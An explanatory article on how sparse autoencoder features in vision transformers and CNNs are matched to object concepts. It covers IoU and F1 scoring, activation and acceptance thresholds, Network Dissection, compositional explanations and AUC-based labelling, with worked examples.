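# Evaluating whether sparse autoencoder features correspond to object concepts

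## What it means for a feature to correspond to an object

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one. It rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The method spread first in research on language models and then moved to vision models, where many features look easy to interpret. One is active on dogs, another on wheels, and another on the dorsal fins of fish. Individual neurons are rarely as easy to interpret, because they often respond to several unrelated things. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for using SAEs.

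Training an SAE involves no labels for dogs or fins. After training, a person or a program names a feature based on where it is active, and that name can be wrong in several ways.

### From an image to a set of vectors

Most of the models in this literature are vision transformers, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The model cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into squares of $P \times P$ pixels, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. For example, in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025) resize images to 256 × 256 pixels and use 16-pixel patches, so each image becomes a 16 × 16 grid. A linear projection turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. It also puts a class token, a vector that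 belongs to no patch, at the front of the sequence.

The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, each with two steps:

$$\mathbf{z}' = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(\mathbf{z})) + \mathbf{z}, \qquad \mathbf{z}_{\text{next}} = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(\mathbf{z}')) + \mathbf{z}'$$

LN normalises each vector. MSA is self-attention, which exchanges information between the vectors, and the MLP is a small network that works on each vector separately. The output is one vector per patch plus the class token's vector, which summarises the whole image and feeds the classifier.

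Self-attention lets every patch vector draw on every other patch, so the vector at a given grid square can contain information about other parts of the image. For example, the vector for a patch of blank kitchen wall can carry the information that the picture shows a kitchen, and a feature active there may be responding to the stove.

An SAE can work on patch vectors or whole-image vectors. If it works on patches, each feature has one value per patch, which gives an activation map that researchers can lay over a segmentation mask. Stevens, Beattie and colleagues take this approach and discard the class token. If it works on whole-image vectors, each feature has a single value per image, so researchers can compare it only with image labels. Klotz and colleagues use whole-image vectors from CLIP (a model trained to match pictures with captions) and DINOv2 (trained on pictures alone). The choice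 affects what a "dog feature" is. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Activation to Intervention* that class-token features combine information from the patches and are closer to the model's predictions, while patch features carry more information about location.

### Encoding and rebuilding a vector

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation vector with $d$ entries. The basic SAE computes

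$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}} f(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation, the encoder, produces $n$ numbers, one per feature, and ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero. The second, the decoder, rebuilds the vector. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in the model's activation space, so if only three features are active, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is a constant plus three scaled directions. The dictionary has many more features than the vector has entries. Stevens, Beattie and colleagues, for example, use $n = 16{,}384$ features for vectors with $d = 1{,}024$ entries.

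Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(\mathbf{x}))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. Ideally $S$ would count the active features (the $L_0$ norm), but a count gives no useful gradient to train on, so the basic version penalises the sum of the activations instead (the $L_1$ norm). This has the side effect of pulling every activation towards zero. Most later variants try to avoid that, or to control sparsity more directly:

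- A ReLU SAE is the version above, in which a feature is active whenever its value exceeds zero.
- A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values for each vector and zeroes the rest, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) do in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.
- A BatchTopK SAE, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applies the limit to a whole batch, so that some vectors get more features than others.
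- A JumpReLU SAE, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learns a separate threshold for each feature and penalises the count itself.
- A Matryoshka SAE, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and makes each rebuild the input alone, which pushes the early features towards general concepts.

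These differences change what "active" means. A TopK SAE keeps only the k features with the highest values at each patch, so a dog feature with the same raw value might be active on an empty lawn but not in a crowded street. Researchers often also set an activation threshold and count a feature as active only when its value exceeds it.

### Why good reconstruction is not enough

Neither term of the loss depends on whether a person would recognise what a feature represents. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per input can reconstruct every vector perfectly by giving each its own feature. Such an SAE is a lookup table, and we would learn nothing about the model from it even though it has the best possible score.

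Realistic dictionaries have milder versions of the problem. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues describe how an SAE can use one fewer active feature by merging "red" and "triangle" into "red triangle", even where the model treats colour and shape as independent. It can also split a broad concept into several narrow ones (feature splitting). Both changes lower the loss, but the dictionary then lacks the feature a researcher was hoping to find.

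Stevens, Beattie and colleagues compared two kinds of SAE with two older methods, k-means and principal component analysis (PCA), on ADE20K, a set of scene photographs with masks for 150 object classes. K-means replaces each patch vector with the nearest of 16,384 cluster centres, while PCA describes vectors by their directions of greatest variance. Error is scaled so that always guessing the average vector gives an error of 1. A class counts as covered if its best-matching feature has an average precision of at least 0.3. Average precision is the share of a feature's active patches that contain the class, averaged over all activation thresholds.

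| Method | Reconstruction error | Active features per patch | Share of classes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.352 | 256 | 0.079 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.460 | 64.1 | 0.417 |
| k-means | 0.619 | 1 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.702 | 6.5 | 0.450 |

The method with the lowest reconstruction error covered about 12 of the 150 classes, while the method with the highest error covered the most. The methods in the table use very different numbers of active features, so the comparison is not an equal one, but it does show that reconstruction error does not measure how meaningful the features are.

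Poor reconstruction is still a defect, since an SAE cannot have a feature for information it discards. When Gao and colleagues replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE, GPT-4 performed only as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. Reconstruction error measures how much of the model the features account for together, but not what any one feature stands for. Klotz and colleagues conclude that researchers have to test that separately.

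### Counting agreement

The usual test compares two sets of places. Depending on the study a place is a pixel, a patch or a whole image. Let $A$ be the places where the feature is active, $C$ the places that hold the concept, and $N$ the number of places in all. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{prevalence} = \frac{|C|}{N}$$

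$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,|A \cap C|}{|A| + |C|}$$

Precision is the share of the feature's active places that hold the concept. Recall is the share of the concept's places where the feature is active. Prevalence is how common the concept is. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of places where the feature is active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

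*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a small example of why more than one of these is needed. It uses six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit is active on only the first three, so its true concept is "pet". Four candidate names score as follows.

| Name | Precision | Recall | IoU | F1 | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
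| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 |

Precision alone cannot tell "pet" from the overly broad "animal", and recall alone cannot tell it from the overly narrow "dog" and "cat". IoU and F1 both pick out the right name. (Oikarinen and colleagues attach the words "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the name as a prediction of when the unit will be active. The numbers are the same, but readers who compare papers can easily trip over this.)

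IoU and F1 carry the same information about any one pair, since

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{IoU}}{1 + \text{IoU}}$$

To see this, let $t$ be the number of shared places and $s$ be $|A| + |C|$. Then IoU is $t/(s-t)$ and F1 is $2t/s$, and substituting the first into the formula gives the second. The two scores therefore always rank single pairs in the same order, though averages over many pairs can rank differently. An IoU of 0.5 corresponds to an F1 of 0.67, so an acceptance threshold of 0.5, the score above which a researcher declares a match, is stricter for IoU than for F1.

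A feature that is active at random has an expected precision equal to the object's prevalence. A feature that is active everywhere has the same precision, along with perfect recall. A precision of 0.3 is therefore thirty times chance for an object that fills 1% of patches, but no better than chance for sky that fills 30%. In the table, "animal" has perfect precision only because every image shows an animal. Stevens, Beattie and colleagues found that body parts covering more patches in a set of fish photographs got higher average precision, and they infer that SAEs recover common structures more reliably. They may well be right, but the chance level of average precision also rises with prevalence, which could explain some of the increase.

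### Two directions of search

Given a score $s(i, c)$ for every feature $i$ and concept $c$, we can look for a match in two ways. We can fix a feature and search the concepts to find out what the feature means, or fix a concept and search the features to find out whether the SAE has a feature for that object.

$$c^*(i) = \arg\max_c s(i, c) \qquad \text{versus} \qquad i^*(c) = \arg\max_i s(i, c)$$

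Oikarinen and colleagues start with a feature and look for the concept it matches, as do researchers who look at the images that activate a feature most strongly and describe what they see. Gao and colleagues start with the concept instead. For each of 61 yes-or-no tasks, they fitted a one-variable classifier to every feature and kept the best. Stevens, Beattie and colleagues did the same with the classes of ADE20K, and Klotz and colleagues picked the feature with the highest F1 for each annotated attribute.

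Papers often switch between the two answers, which can conflict. Suppose an SAE contains the "pet" feature above and no better candidate for dogs. Searching for the feature that best matches "dog" returns the "pet" feature, with an F1 of 0.80. A paper could easily report this as a dog feature, even though searching for the concept that best matches it returns "pet".

Success in one direction is also weak evidence of success in the other. Matching each of ADE20K's 150 classes to its best feature covers at most 150 of 16,384 features, under 1% of the dictionary, so nearly all the features would remain unexplained even if every class had a good match. Conversely, every feature could have a clear meaning while many objects have no feature of their own. The two directions also produce different errors. Searching thousands of features for one that matches a concept will turn up some good scores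 by luck, and more as the dictionary grows, which is why Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an SAE with random weights. Searching a list of concepts for one that describes a feature always returns something from the list, even if the right name isn't on it.

### Four claims of rising strength

"This is a dog feature" can mean at least four things. The weakest is that the feature fires where dogs are. Recall measures this, but a feature that fires everywhere also has perfect recall.

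The next condition is that the feature fires only where the object is present. Testing this means measuring precision, which for a dog feature requires checking places without dogs. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) found a feature in CLIP that is active on Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana, and inactive on Machu Picchu and the Argentine flag. They then looked for a counterpart in DINOv2 and found a feature that also fired on the Brazilian pictures, but the images that activated it most strongly in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, were of lamps. The evidence for the CLIP feature is only a handful of pictures, but the DINOv2 feature shows that a match can hold on chosen examples and fail on others.

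Galleries of top images show where a feature fires most strongly but omit cases where the object appears and the feature doesn't fire. Gao and colleagues cite a language-model feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" got a high interpretability score even though it also covers every other use of the word.

The third claim is that the feature fires *because of* the object. Even high overlap scores cannot establish this, because boats tend to appear with water, so a water feature will score well on photographs labelled "boat". Gu and colleagues show pairs of features that are active on nearly the same images and regions, so no mask can separate them, although one tracks whether a pattern is present and the other tracks how dense it is. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) adds that top-activating patches explain a feature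 well only if the feature is spatially localised, as one would expect when attention lets distant patches drive a response. Changing the object while leaving the rest of the image alone helps test the causal claim. Klotz and colleagues use pairs of pictures in which an image editor has removed an object, such as an umbrella, from one picture, and check whether the matched feature switches off.

The fourth and strongest claim is that the model uses the feature, and the evidence for it comes from intervening on the feature. Stevens, Chao and colleagues alter one feature's value, rebuild the activation vector, add back the original reconstruction error so that nothing else changes, and compare the model's outputs before and after. A changed output shows that the feature's direction affects the prediction, but, as Gu and colleagues note, it does not identify the visual property behind the change.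 For example, a classifier could use a water feature to recognise boats. If that feature had been labelled "the boat feature", the fourth claim would be true of it, but the third would be false.

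## How overlap with segmentation masks is scored, and what the thresholds do

IoU compares two sets of locations, but a feature's activation map is a grid of numbers, usually much coarser than the segmentation mask. Computing IoU therefore requires deciding which values are high enough to count as "active" and how to align the grid with the mask. The usual method comes from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), where it was developed for convolutional neural networks, which are image models that slide small learned filters across a picture. Each filter, or unit, has a response at every position, and these responses form its activation map. The same steps work for an SAE feature, but Bau and colleagues chose their numerical settings for units.

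### The Network Dissection procedure

Bau and colleagues wanted to compare networks by how many of their units match a concept that people can name. They merged several annotated image collections into one, called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts that range from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For every unit, they then did the following:

1. Compute the unit's activation map for each image.
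2. Choose an activation threshold $T_k$ that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in the data set.
3. Enlarge each map to the resolution of the masks by bilinear interpolation (which fills the gaps between grid positions with weighted averages), and count a pixel as active if its value is at least $T_k$.
4. For each concept, add up the intersections over all images, add up the unions, and divide one total by the other.
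5. Keep the concept with the highest score.
6. Call the unit a detector for that concept if the score is above 0.04.

If $M_k(\mathbf{x})$ is the active region of unit $k$ on image $\mathbf{x}$ and $L_c(\mathbf{x})$ is the mask for concept $c$, the score is

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cap L_c(\mathbf{x})|}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cup L_c(\mathbf{x})|}$$

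The sums exclude images with no labels in the concept's category, because a photograph that nobody annotated for objects can't show whether a unit detects dogs.

The 0.5% in step 2 is a relative threshold. Each unit gets its own cut-off value, so all units are active equally often. The 0.04 in step 6 is an acceptance threshold. Bau and colleagues report that their results are insensitive to it, meaning that a different threshold changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the networks in the same order. That was enough for their purpose, but whether an individual unit counts as a detector can still depend on the threshold. A unit with a best score of 0.05 for lamps is a lamp detector at a threshold of 0.04 but not at 0.06.

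They also checked the labels with human raters, who saw 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer, against 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer they accepted only 37%, against 82%. (Both figures cover only units for which raters had already agreed with a human-written label.)

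### What Net2Vec changed

*Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) kept the 0.5% threshold but started from a concept and searched for the unit that segments it best. It also applied the threshold before enlarging the activation map, which changes the shape of the active region. If we enlarge first, a strong response spreads into the space around it, while a response barely above the threshold shrinks to almost nothing. If we apply the threshold first, both responses cover areas of the same size.

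A more important change was to choose the unit that scores best on one set of images and report its score on another, so that luck in the selection doesn't inflate it.

Fong and Vedaldi's formula also sums only over images that contain the concept. If a dog unit were active on every photograph of a carpet, the photographs without a dog would not affect its score. Under the Network Dissection rule, those photographs would add to the union and lower the score. So two papers can both report a pooled IoU with a 0.5% cut and still not have comparable scores.

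One experiment compared the best single unit with a weighted combination of all the units in a layer. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well for 75.7% of the 682 concepts that had masks. Low scores for all the individual units therefore don't show that the network has no information about an object.

### One feature at three activation thresholds

Suppose a vision transformer divides an image into 256 patches and a dog covers 40 of them. One feature is strongly active on part of the dog, less active on the rest of the dog, and weakly active on some of the background. We could set the activation threshold at any of three levels.

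| Activation threshold | Active patches | Of these, on the dog | Precision | Recall | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 12 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Middle | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Loose | 80 | 38 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

For the middle row, the union is 30 + 40 − 24 = 46 patches, which gives an IoU of 24/46 = 0.52 and an F1 of 48/70 = 0.69.

The feature is the same in all three rows, but the acceptance threshold on IoU determines where it counts as a dog feature: only in the middle row at 0.5, in two rows at 0.4, and in all three at 0.04. The strict row has the lowest IoU and F1 even though every active patch is on the dog. Its 12 active patches can cover at most 12 of the dog's 40, so no feature with that many active patches could have an IoU above 0.30.

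### Chance scores and ceilings

We can work out in general how much of a score comes from activity and prevalence alone. Let $q$ be the feature's activity rate, meaning the share of places where it is active, and let $p$ be the prevalence of the concept. If the two are unrelated, they coincide in a share $pq$ of places, so

$$\text{IoU}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{pq}{p + q - pq}$$

The overlap can never be larger than the smaller of the two sets, and the union can never be smaller than the larger one, so

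$$\text{IoU}_{\text{max}} = \frac{\min(p, q)}{\max(p, q)}$$

Here are both values for an object that covers 1% of places and for one that covers 10%.

| Activity rate $q$ | Chance, $p = 0.01$ | Ceiling, $p = 0.01$ | Chance, $p = 0.1$ | Ceiling, $p = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.50 | 0.017 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.10 | 0.053 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.02 | 0.091 | 0.20 |

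With $p = q = 0.1$, a feature that has nothing to do with the object is expected to score 0.053, which is enough to pass the 0.04 threshold. With $q = 0.005$ and $p = 0.1$, a feature that is never active outside the object cannot score above 0.05, so it passes only if it is nearly perfect. For any object that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, a unit with an activity rate of 0.5% cannot reach 0.04 whatever it does. (This limit is approximate for Network Dissection, because a unit's activity rate on the scored images can differ from its rate on the whole data set.)

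*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls the 0.04 threshold "surprisingly low" and objects that Bau and colleagues never explain it. It also notes that even their best example units reach an IoU of only about 0.3. But low scores are partly a result of the procedure. The chance score can't exceed the activity rate, which Bau and colleagues fixed at 0.005 for every unit, so 0.04 is at least eight times chance for every concept. The threshold did need a justification, but a score of 0.04 is substantial when the highest possible score is 0.05.

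What the threshold lacks is a constant meaning across concepts. Rearranging the definition of IoU gives the precision that a feature needs in order to reach a given score:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{IoU}}{1 + \text{IoU}} \left(1 + \frac{p}{q}\right)$$

With $q = 0.005$, a unit needs a precision of 0.81 to reach an IoU of 0.04 for an object that covers 10% of pixels, 0.19 for one that covers 2%, and only 0.08 for one that covers 0.5%. A unit can therefore count as a detector for a small object even if more than nine in ten of the pixels where it is active fall outside that object.

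The same acceptance threshold also has a different effect when researchers change the activation cut. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) uses the top 1% of activations instead of the top 0.5%, but still drops units that score below 0.04. The larger cut doubles the maximum overlap score for an object covering 10% of pixels and roughly halves the extra precision that a large class needs.

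Ecologists have the same problem when they measure whether two species live in the same places, because the Jaccard index they use is the same as IoU. *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* addresses it by testing each value against a null model in which the species are independent. We could test features the same way, but neighbouring patches are far from independent, so treating each patch as a separate observation would produce too many significant matches.

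### Sparse features and the cut at zero

With SAE features, researchers often skip the relative threshold and count every positive value as active. The activity rate then depends on how the SAE was trained and can vary widely between SAEs and between features of the same SAE.

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports the average number of active features per patch for SAEs with different sparsity penalties. As the penalty falls to a tenth of its highest value, this average rises from 57 to 598 in one early layer of CLIP and from 250 to 1,479 in the next. If the dictionary stays the same size, the average feature in the least sparse SAE is active about six to ten times as often as in the sparsest one, which changes its chance scores and ceilings. Comparing the two SAEs at a fixed acceptance threshold would mix up the quality of the features with how often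 they are active.

The sparsest SAEs have the opposite problem. With 16,384 features of which 64 are active at each patch, the average activity rate is 0.4%, and with 6.5 active features it is 0.04%. A feature at that second rate has a ceiling of 0.004 for an object that covers 10% of patches. It could be a perfect detector for dogs in one particular pose and still fall far short of any acceptance threshold in use. (Averages hide a lot here, since some features in a dictionary are hundreds of times more active than others.)

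The relative threshold from Network Dissection doesn't carry over cleanly either. If a feature is positive at only 0.1% of patches, no positive threshold leaves 0.5% of patches active. The usual way of computing the cut-off then returns zero, and a program that follows step 3 literally, marking every value of *at least* the threshold, will count the feature as active everywhere. A strict inequality avoids this, but the feature is still active at 0.1% of patches rather than 0.5%, so features no longer share the same activity rate, as Bau and colleagues intended.

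Raising the activation threshold above zero helps when a feature has a long tail of weak activations mostly unrelated to its main concept. In *Human-like Content Analysis for Generative AI with Language-Grounded Sparse Encoders* (2025), a higher threshold left fewer features active and lowered all the measures the study used to describe generated images. The lower values also made it easier to tell two image generators apart. So a threshold that suits one purpose may be a bad choice for another, and a paper that reports results at only one threshold doesn't show what they would be at others.

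### Fitting a coarse grid to a fine mask

A vision transformer patch is often 16 pixels wide, while segmentation masks follow an object's outline to the pixel. The two ways to match their resolutions both work poorly for small objects.

We can enlarge the map, as Bau and colleagues did. Imagine an object of exactly one patch's size that lies across the corner where four patches meet. A feature that is active on all four has found the object, but the active area is four times too large, so the IoU is 0.25. If the object had happened to sit squarely on one patch, the same response would have scored 1. For a square object $s$ patches wide, shifted by half a patch in both directions, a feature active on every patch it touches scores

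$$\text{IoU} = \left(\frac{s}{s+1}\right)^2$$

which is 0.64 for an object four patches wide and 0.83 for one that is ten patches wide. Large objects hardly suffer from the grid.

The alternative is to shrink the mask to the resolution of the feature map. *ESSI* (2026), a study of SAEs in an image generator, counts a patch as part of the object if the mask covers more than half of the patch's pixels. This makes a perfect score possible again, but some objects are lost. With 16-pixel patches, a vertical pole 8 pixels wide never fills more than half of any patch, so it is missing from the shrunken mask even if it runs the full height of a 256 × 256 image and covers 3% of the pixels. Every patch where a feature responds to the pole would then count as a false positive. Counting every patch that the object touches would keep the pole but make it up to four times its real width.

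Fong and Vedaldi saw the effect of resolution on real networks. A GoogLeNet layer with a 7 × 7 grid segmented concepts worse than a VGG-16 layer with a 14 × 14 grid, but an earlier GoogLeNet layer with a 14 × 14 grid did better than VGG-16. The first comparison alone could have suggested that VGG-16 represents objects more cleanly. Many of the concepts on which their weighted combinations failed were also small, covering under 1% of the image on average, although some had too few training examples.

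### Pooled scores and per-image scores

The Network Dissection score is the total intersection divided by the total union, with both counted in pixels over the whole data set. Computing an IoU for each image and averaging the results can give a very different score.

Suppose we have ten photographs of dogs. In one, the dog fills 100 patches, and the feature is active on 90 of these and nowhere else. In each of the other nine, the dog fills 4 patches and the feature is inactive. The pooled IoU is 90/136 = 0.66, which looks like a good dog feature, but the average over images is 0.09 because the feature missed nine of the ten dogs. The pooled score is suited to measuring the share of total dog area that the feature accounts for, and large objects dominate it. The per-image score is suited to weighting each photograph equally, but it is undefined for images with no dog and no activity, so researchers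 have to report how they handled those images.

When Fong and Vedaldi scored single images, the best unit for a concept had an IoU of exactly 0 on many of them, often because no position in the image had passed the activation threshold. The threshold keeps only the top 0.5% of positions, which is an average of about 1.3 positions per image on a 16 × 16 grid and one position in every four images on a 7 × 7 grid. Most units will therefore have no positions above the threshold on most images, including many that show their object.

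The best activation threshold may also depend on how the scores are averaged. *Affordance2Action* (2026), which is about the parts of objects that robots can grasp or use, tests a range of thresholds on predicted heatmaps. These heatmaps are scored the same way as SAE features.

| Threshold | Mean per-image IoU (%) | Pooled IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28.45 | 36.39 |
| 0.2 | 28.23 | 36.71 |
| 0.3 | 27.70 | 36.43 |
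| 0.5 | 25.76 | 34.66 |
| 0.9 | 15.77 | 23.96 |

The per-image score is highest at a threshold of 0.1 and the pooled score at 0.2, but the differences between those rows are too small to mean much. It matters more that the pooled score is about eight points higher than the per-image score in every row, and that a poor choice of threshold can lower either score by more than a third.

### The dispute over "object detectors"

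In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) claimed that a network trained only to classify scenes learns units that detect objects, and Network Dissection seemed to confirm this on a larger scale. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) argued that these units should not be called object detectors.

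Gale and colleagues' clearest example is a unit in AlexNet that looks like a detector for Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show a Monarch. But the images included 1,241 Monarchs, so a threshold that admits only those 60 images misses 95% of the Monarchs, and 72 Monarchs didn't activate the unit at all. The researchers then looked for the threshold with the greatest *informedness*, the share of Monarchs above the threshold minus the share of all other images above it. The informedness was 0.82, which is high, but over 99% of the images above that threshold were not Monarchs.

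Gale and colleagues also tested 49 units, from three networks, that *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the longer version of the original study, lists as bus detectors. Their IoU scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.17. Gale and colleagues ran the units on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them from three bus classes, and looked at the 100 images that activated each unit most. No unit had more than 58 buses among its 100 images, and nine had none. IoU also predicted these counts poorly. The unit with 58 buses had an IoU of 0.08, while the one with the highest IoU, 0.17, had 27.

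One defense of the overlap score is that false-alarm figures depend heavily on how rare the class is. When Gale and colleagues report false alarms of 99%, they mean the share of above-threshold images that belong to other classes. Monarchs made up 0.17% of the images. A rule that caught 92% of them and wrongly admitted only 10% of everything else would have an informedness of 0.82, but about 98% of the images it picked would still be something else. Similarly, 58 buses in 100 images is nearly 200 times the number expected from a random draw.

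Another reply is that the two tests measure different things. Network Dissection checks *where* in an image a unit is active, using photographs in which annotators have outlined every object. ImageNet has one label per photograph. If a picture labelled "traffic light" has a bus in the background and the bus unit is active on it, that counts as a success on the first test and a false alarm on the second. It's hard to say how many false alarms are of this kind without looking at them, but I doubt this could explain the units with no buses among their top 100.

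Bau and colleagues also found evidence that the matches are not accidental. They randomly rotated the activation space of one AlexNet layer, which keeps all of its information but mixes the units together. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. If any direction in the space scored as well as a unit, the rotation should have made no difference.

None of this shows that the bus units are bus detectors in the ordinary sense. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that the disagreement is partly about terminology, and they suggest a modest standard in which a unit should, at some threshold, have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. This means recall and precision are both above 0.5, which together imply an IoU above 1/3. The dog feature from the worked example meets this standard at the middle threshold but not at the other two. An IoU of 0.04 is far below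 1/3, though with only 0.5% of positions active, most units could not reach 1/3 for a common object. The Network Dissection score is good evidence that a unit has something to do with buses, but weak evidence that we could use it to find them.

### Labels made of several concepts

A unit may have a low score because its concept is missing from the list. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, tried to fix this by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They kept the 0.5% cut and the pooled IoU, but instead of stopping at the best single concept they combined it with others, kept the ten best formulas, extended those again, and so on up to a chosen length. (Computer scientists call this a beam search.)

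"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" labels the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, trained to recognise scenes, with logical formulas that combine concepts. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of ten. One unit's single-concept label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its longer formula, which includes sports pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts but excludes football fields, scores 0.17. The unit seems to respond to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was the closest single label available. Another unit was labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" because the images share vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

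The increase in IoU is weaker evidence than it looks, because allowing longer formulas as well as short ones can only raise the best score or leave it unchanged, even for a unit that responds to nothing in particular. A formula with enough ORs can also describe a unit that responds to several unrelated things. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% were active on at least some unrelated concepts. A high score on a long formula could therefore be evidence against a feature standing for *one* object. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) also points out that a beam search can miss the best formula, because it discards candidates that would have scored well once extended.

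Compositional labels also depend on the activation threshold, so they describe only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, therefore divide a unit's activations into several ranges and search for a separate label in each. For example, a unit might be strongly active on dogs and weakly active on animals in general, and a single threshold would show only one of these.

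*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) reports that, with one existing method, the mean IoU is 0.193 in one range of activations and 0.115 in the next. The source of the masks affects the score at least as much. Within a single range, the mean IoU is 0.077 with human annotations and 0.276 with masks from OpenSeeD, an automatic segmentation model. With an acceptance threshold of 0.1, the average unit would therefore be rejected using the human annotations but accepted using the OpenSeeD masks.

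### Ranking without an activation threshold

If the activation threshold causes so much trouble, we might try to do without it. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, use the area under the ROC curve (AUC) in a method they call INVERT. It needs only image labels, not masks. They reduce each activation map to one number per image, usually its average, and compute

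$$\text{AUC} = P\big(f(\text{image without the concept}) < f(\text{image with the concept})\big)$$

for randomly drawn images. A score of 1 means that every image with the concept has a higher activation than every image without it, and 0.5 is chance regardless of prevalence. The AUC is also equivalent to the statistic of the Mann–Whitney test, so each label comes with a p-value.

The label with the best AUC is often not the one with the best IoU. On the last convolutional layers of a ResNet-18, labels that Bykov and colleagues chose by AUC averaged 0.90 on AUC but only 0.006 on IoU. Labels from Network Dissection averaged 0.84 on AUC and 0.058 on IoU. One layer earlier, the labels with the best IoU had an average AUC of 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. For one unit in that layer, the best label by IoU was "car" and the best by AUC was "ocean". The ocean label had an IoU of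 zero, even though ocean scenes were among the images that activated the unit most.

Bykov and colleagues take this as evidence against IoU, which is reasonable for that earlier layer. They also tested both methods on the output units of ImageNet classifiers, whose meaning is known in advance. INVERT found the right class for 73% to 87% of these units, compared with about 19% for Network Dissection. That comparison is unfair to Network Dissection because each output unit has one value per image and no activation map, and the masks were rectangles made from bounding boxes.

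AUC is barely affected by false positives when a concept is rare. The hypothetical rule for Monarchs above, with 92% hits and 10% false positives, implies an AUC of at least 0.83, although under 2% of the selected images show a Monarch. Rare concepts also reach extreme AUCs by luck. If only one image in the data set has a certain label, the AUC is that image's rank, and among hundreds of such labels one is likely to be near the top. Bykov and colleagues noticed that the best-scoring labels tended to be narrow, and set a minimum share of images that a label must cover, which is a threshold on the concept rather than on the activation. For one ResNet-18 unit, the best formula described three kinds of large vehicle and covered 0.3% of images, with an AUC of 0.96. When they required at least 1%, the best formula was broader, describing public transport and motor vehicles, with an AUC of 0.82.

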